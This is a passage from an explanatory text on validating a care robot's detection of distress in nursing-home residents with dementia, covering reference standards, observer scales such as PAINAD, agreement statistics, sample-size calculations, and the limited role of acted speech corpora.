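### When residents cannot say how they feel

These checks need a reference standard, which is the judgement treated as correct. The first choice for a claim about feelings is the resident's own answer, and many people with dementia can give one. In *Concordance of self- and informant-rated depressive symptoms in nursing home residents*, 121 of 162 residents had a self-rated depression score, although most of the 162 had moderately severe dementia. Madsø, Flo-Groeneboom and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Momentary Well-Being in People Living With Dementia*, conclude that self-report seems the best way to measure emotions in mild to moderate dementia.

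Relatives and staff are an imperfect substitute for residents' own reports, since Madsø and colleagues note that both groups consistently rate well-being lower than residents do. Care records can be worse. *The Resident Assessment Instrument-Minimum Data Set 2.0 quality indicators* describes two nursing homes whose records showed different rates of depression, while interviews found no significant difference. The researchers concluded that the records measured how well staff detected symptoms. A robot that matched such records would miss the same symptoms the staff missed.

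The remaining option is a trained observer with a structured scale. On PAINAD, a scale for pain in advanced dementia, the observer gives 0 to 2 points each for breathing, negative vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and whether someone can console the person. A total of 2 or more counts as pain. For emotions, observers can use the Observed Emotion Rating Scale, which covers pleasure, interest, anger, anxiety or fear, and sadness.

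Madsø and colleagues reviewed 22 such instruments for well-being and could not recommend any outright. Eight met the standard for agreement between observers, but only the Observed Emotion Rating Scale and a measure of engagement in activities did so on high-quality evidence. Even for the emotion scale, the reviewers favour the positive items because negative emotions are so infrequent, which is a problem for a maker that wants to detect distress.

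Research on pain scales is more extensive but still uneven. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* reports high agreement between observers using the PAINAD scale (0.79 to 0.94), but describes the overall evidence as limited and finds inadequate evidence that the scale works across cultures. In *Pain Assessment in Dementia*, McLennan, Winters and colleagues found 26 observational pain tools and rated most studies of them as low quality.

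Two well-regarded pain scales can also disagree about the same people. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, assessed 63 patients with dementia in London. At rest, PAINAD indicated pain in 39.7% of them, while only about 14% of PainChek assessments did. Two people using PainChek independently chose the same category 78.3% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement because most assessments fell in the "no pain" category. Cohen's kappa, the two-rater counterpart of Fleiss' kappa, was therefore only 0.15. Agreement on the total score was higher, at about 0.7, and the researchers judged PainChek valid and reliable.

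An observer's errors can make a good robot score badly. Suppose Bramble detects distress perfectly, while the observer detects 80% of it and wrongly reports it in 2% of the other checks. In 1,000 checks with 20 real cases, the observer marks 16 of them and about 20 false ones. Bramble matches only 16 of the observer's 36 cases, so its measured sensitivity is about 45%. A bad robot can also score well if it makes the same mistakes as the observer, such as taking a stiff face for a sad one.

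Researchers can reduce these errors by having two trained observers rate each moment independently and a third settle disagreements. A panel can also review several sources over time, including the resident's history and what happened next. *The LEADING guideline* sets reporting standards for such panels. For residents who can't communicate their feelings at all, it would be more honest to claim that the robot detects "signs that trained observers interpret as distress".

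### How many residents and how many episodes

The number of distressed moments largely determines how precisely a study can measure sensitivity. The delirium study had 85 residents but only five cases, and the questionnaire found three of them. The questionnaire's sensitivity was therefore 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 95%.

To estimate a sensitivity near 75% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

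n = 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 72

independent episodes of distress. If 2% of checks find distress, that takes 72 / 0.02 = 3,600 checks.

Like turns from one IEMOCAP actor, episodes from one resident are not independent. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar they are. At 0, two episodes from one resident are no more alike than episodes from different residents, and at 1, Bramble detects either all of a resident's episodes or none. With m episodes from each resident, the required number of episodes grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten episodes each and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the study needs about 267 episodes.

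| Episodes from each resident | Episodes needed | Residents | Checks at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 94 | 47 | 4,700 |
| 10 | 267 | 27 | 13,350 |

Recruiting more residents is therefore much more efficient than checking the same ones repeatedly. At five minutes a check, the last design takes over 1,100 hours of observation, compared with about 390 for 47 residents. For *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*, Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021) collected 302 paired assessments from 22 residents. If the correlation were again 0.3, then by the same calculation these would provide only as much information as about 63 independent assessments.

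An equally precise estimate for residents with Parkinson's disease would need just as many episodes from those residents alone. Researchers could find distress faster by checking more often during personal care, but they would have to recalculate the positive predictive value for an ordinary day. They would also have to test other situations separately, since distress at being washed may sound different from loneliness in the evening.

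This is a substantial study, but a company that plans to sell thousands of robots could afford it. Makers of cheaper products could share the cost by testing several robots on the same residents.

### What acted recordings are still good for

Acted recordings are most useful before such a study begins. They let developers try out ideas and compare two models on identical speech. They also work well for regression tests, in which engineers rerun a fixed set of clips after every update to see whether anything has broken. If Bramble's score fell from 78% to 60% after an update, the maker would have good reason to withhold it, whatever the score implied about residents.

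Engineers could also play acted clips through a loudspeaker in a dining room to measure how the room and Bramble's own microphone affect accuracy. Recordings of induced states are a useful next step. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* cites software that distinguished no pain from the strongest heat pain with 73.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

An emotion recogniser trained on older French speakers could do poorly on IEMOCAP because its training data included no young Americans shouting. Making IEMOCAP compulsory would then push the maker to add American actors to that data, with no benefit to residents and possibly some harm. Failing an acted test is still a reasonable ground for suspicion, particularly if the actors speak the residents' language, because software that can't recognise an actor's loud, clear anger is unlikely to recognise a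 resident's faint irritation.

A maker should investigate and explain a poor score on a corpus such as IEMOCAP. The score should not disqualify the product if a sound study in care homes shows that it works, unless the maker's own claim covers speech like that in the corpus.

### Claiming less, or asking

Bramble's maker could avoid much of this work by claiming only that a resident "sounds sad". The reference standard would then be the judgments of a panel of French listeners, but the maker would still have to test the software on residents in their rooms and count the false alarms.

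The narrower claim can also be true but unhelpful, for instance if listeners hear sadness every day in the voice of a resident with Parkinson's disease. Reporting a change in her behaviour that staff can check would be safer.

The other alternative is to ask her. In *Everyday life and boredom of people living with dementia*, Gebhard and Frank (2024) observed 46 residents of German care homes at 2,760 moments and found that the residents spent 47.5% of the day doing nothing. The 17 who gave interviews had similar routines but described very different experiences, from pleasant relaxation to hopelessness, which a camera would have had trouble telling apart.

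A question about feelings can be very simple. In *Effects of a Digital, Person-Centered, Photo-Activity Intervention*, carers asked nursing-home residents with dementia to choose one of five faces, from very unhappy to very happy. Only a minority of carers reported that residents had trouble understanding the scale, although nobody had validated this version. Robots can ask questions too. *Perceptions of the Furhat social robot administering a mental health assessment* describes a pilot in which a robot read out 21 statements about depression, anxiety and stress, recorded the spoken answers and calculated the scores.

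Asking residents how they feel can also produce errors. The resident who was waiting for her scan result told the robot she was fine. Some people would tire of being asked, and residents with severe dementia may not be able to answer at all.

Bramble could combine the two by using its uncertain labels to decide when to ask. The 93 alarms a day in the earlier example would become 93 questions, or a little over two for each resident. A false alarm would take a few seconds of a resident's time instead of five minutes of a carer's. Bramble could call someone whenever a resident said yes to "Would you like someone to come?" A carer would still have to check on residents who cannot answer.
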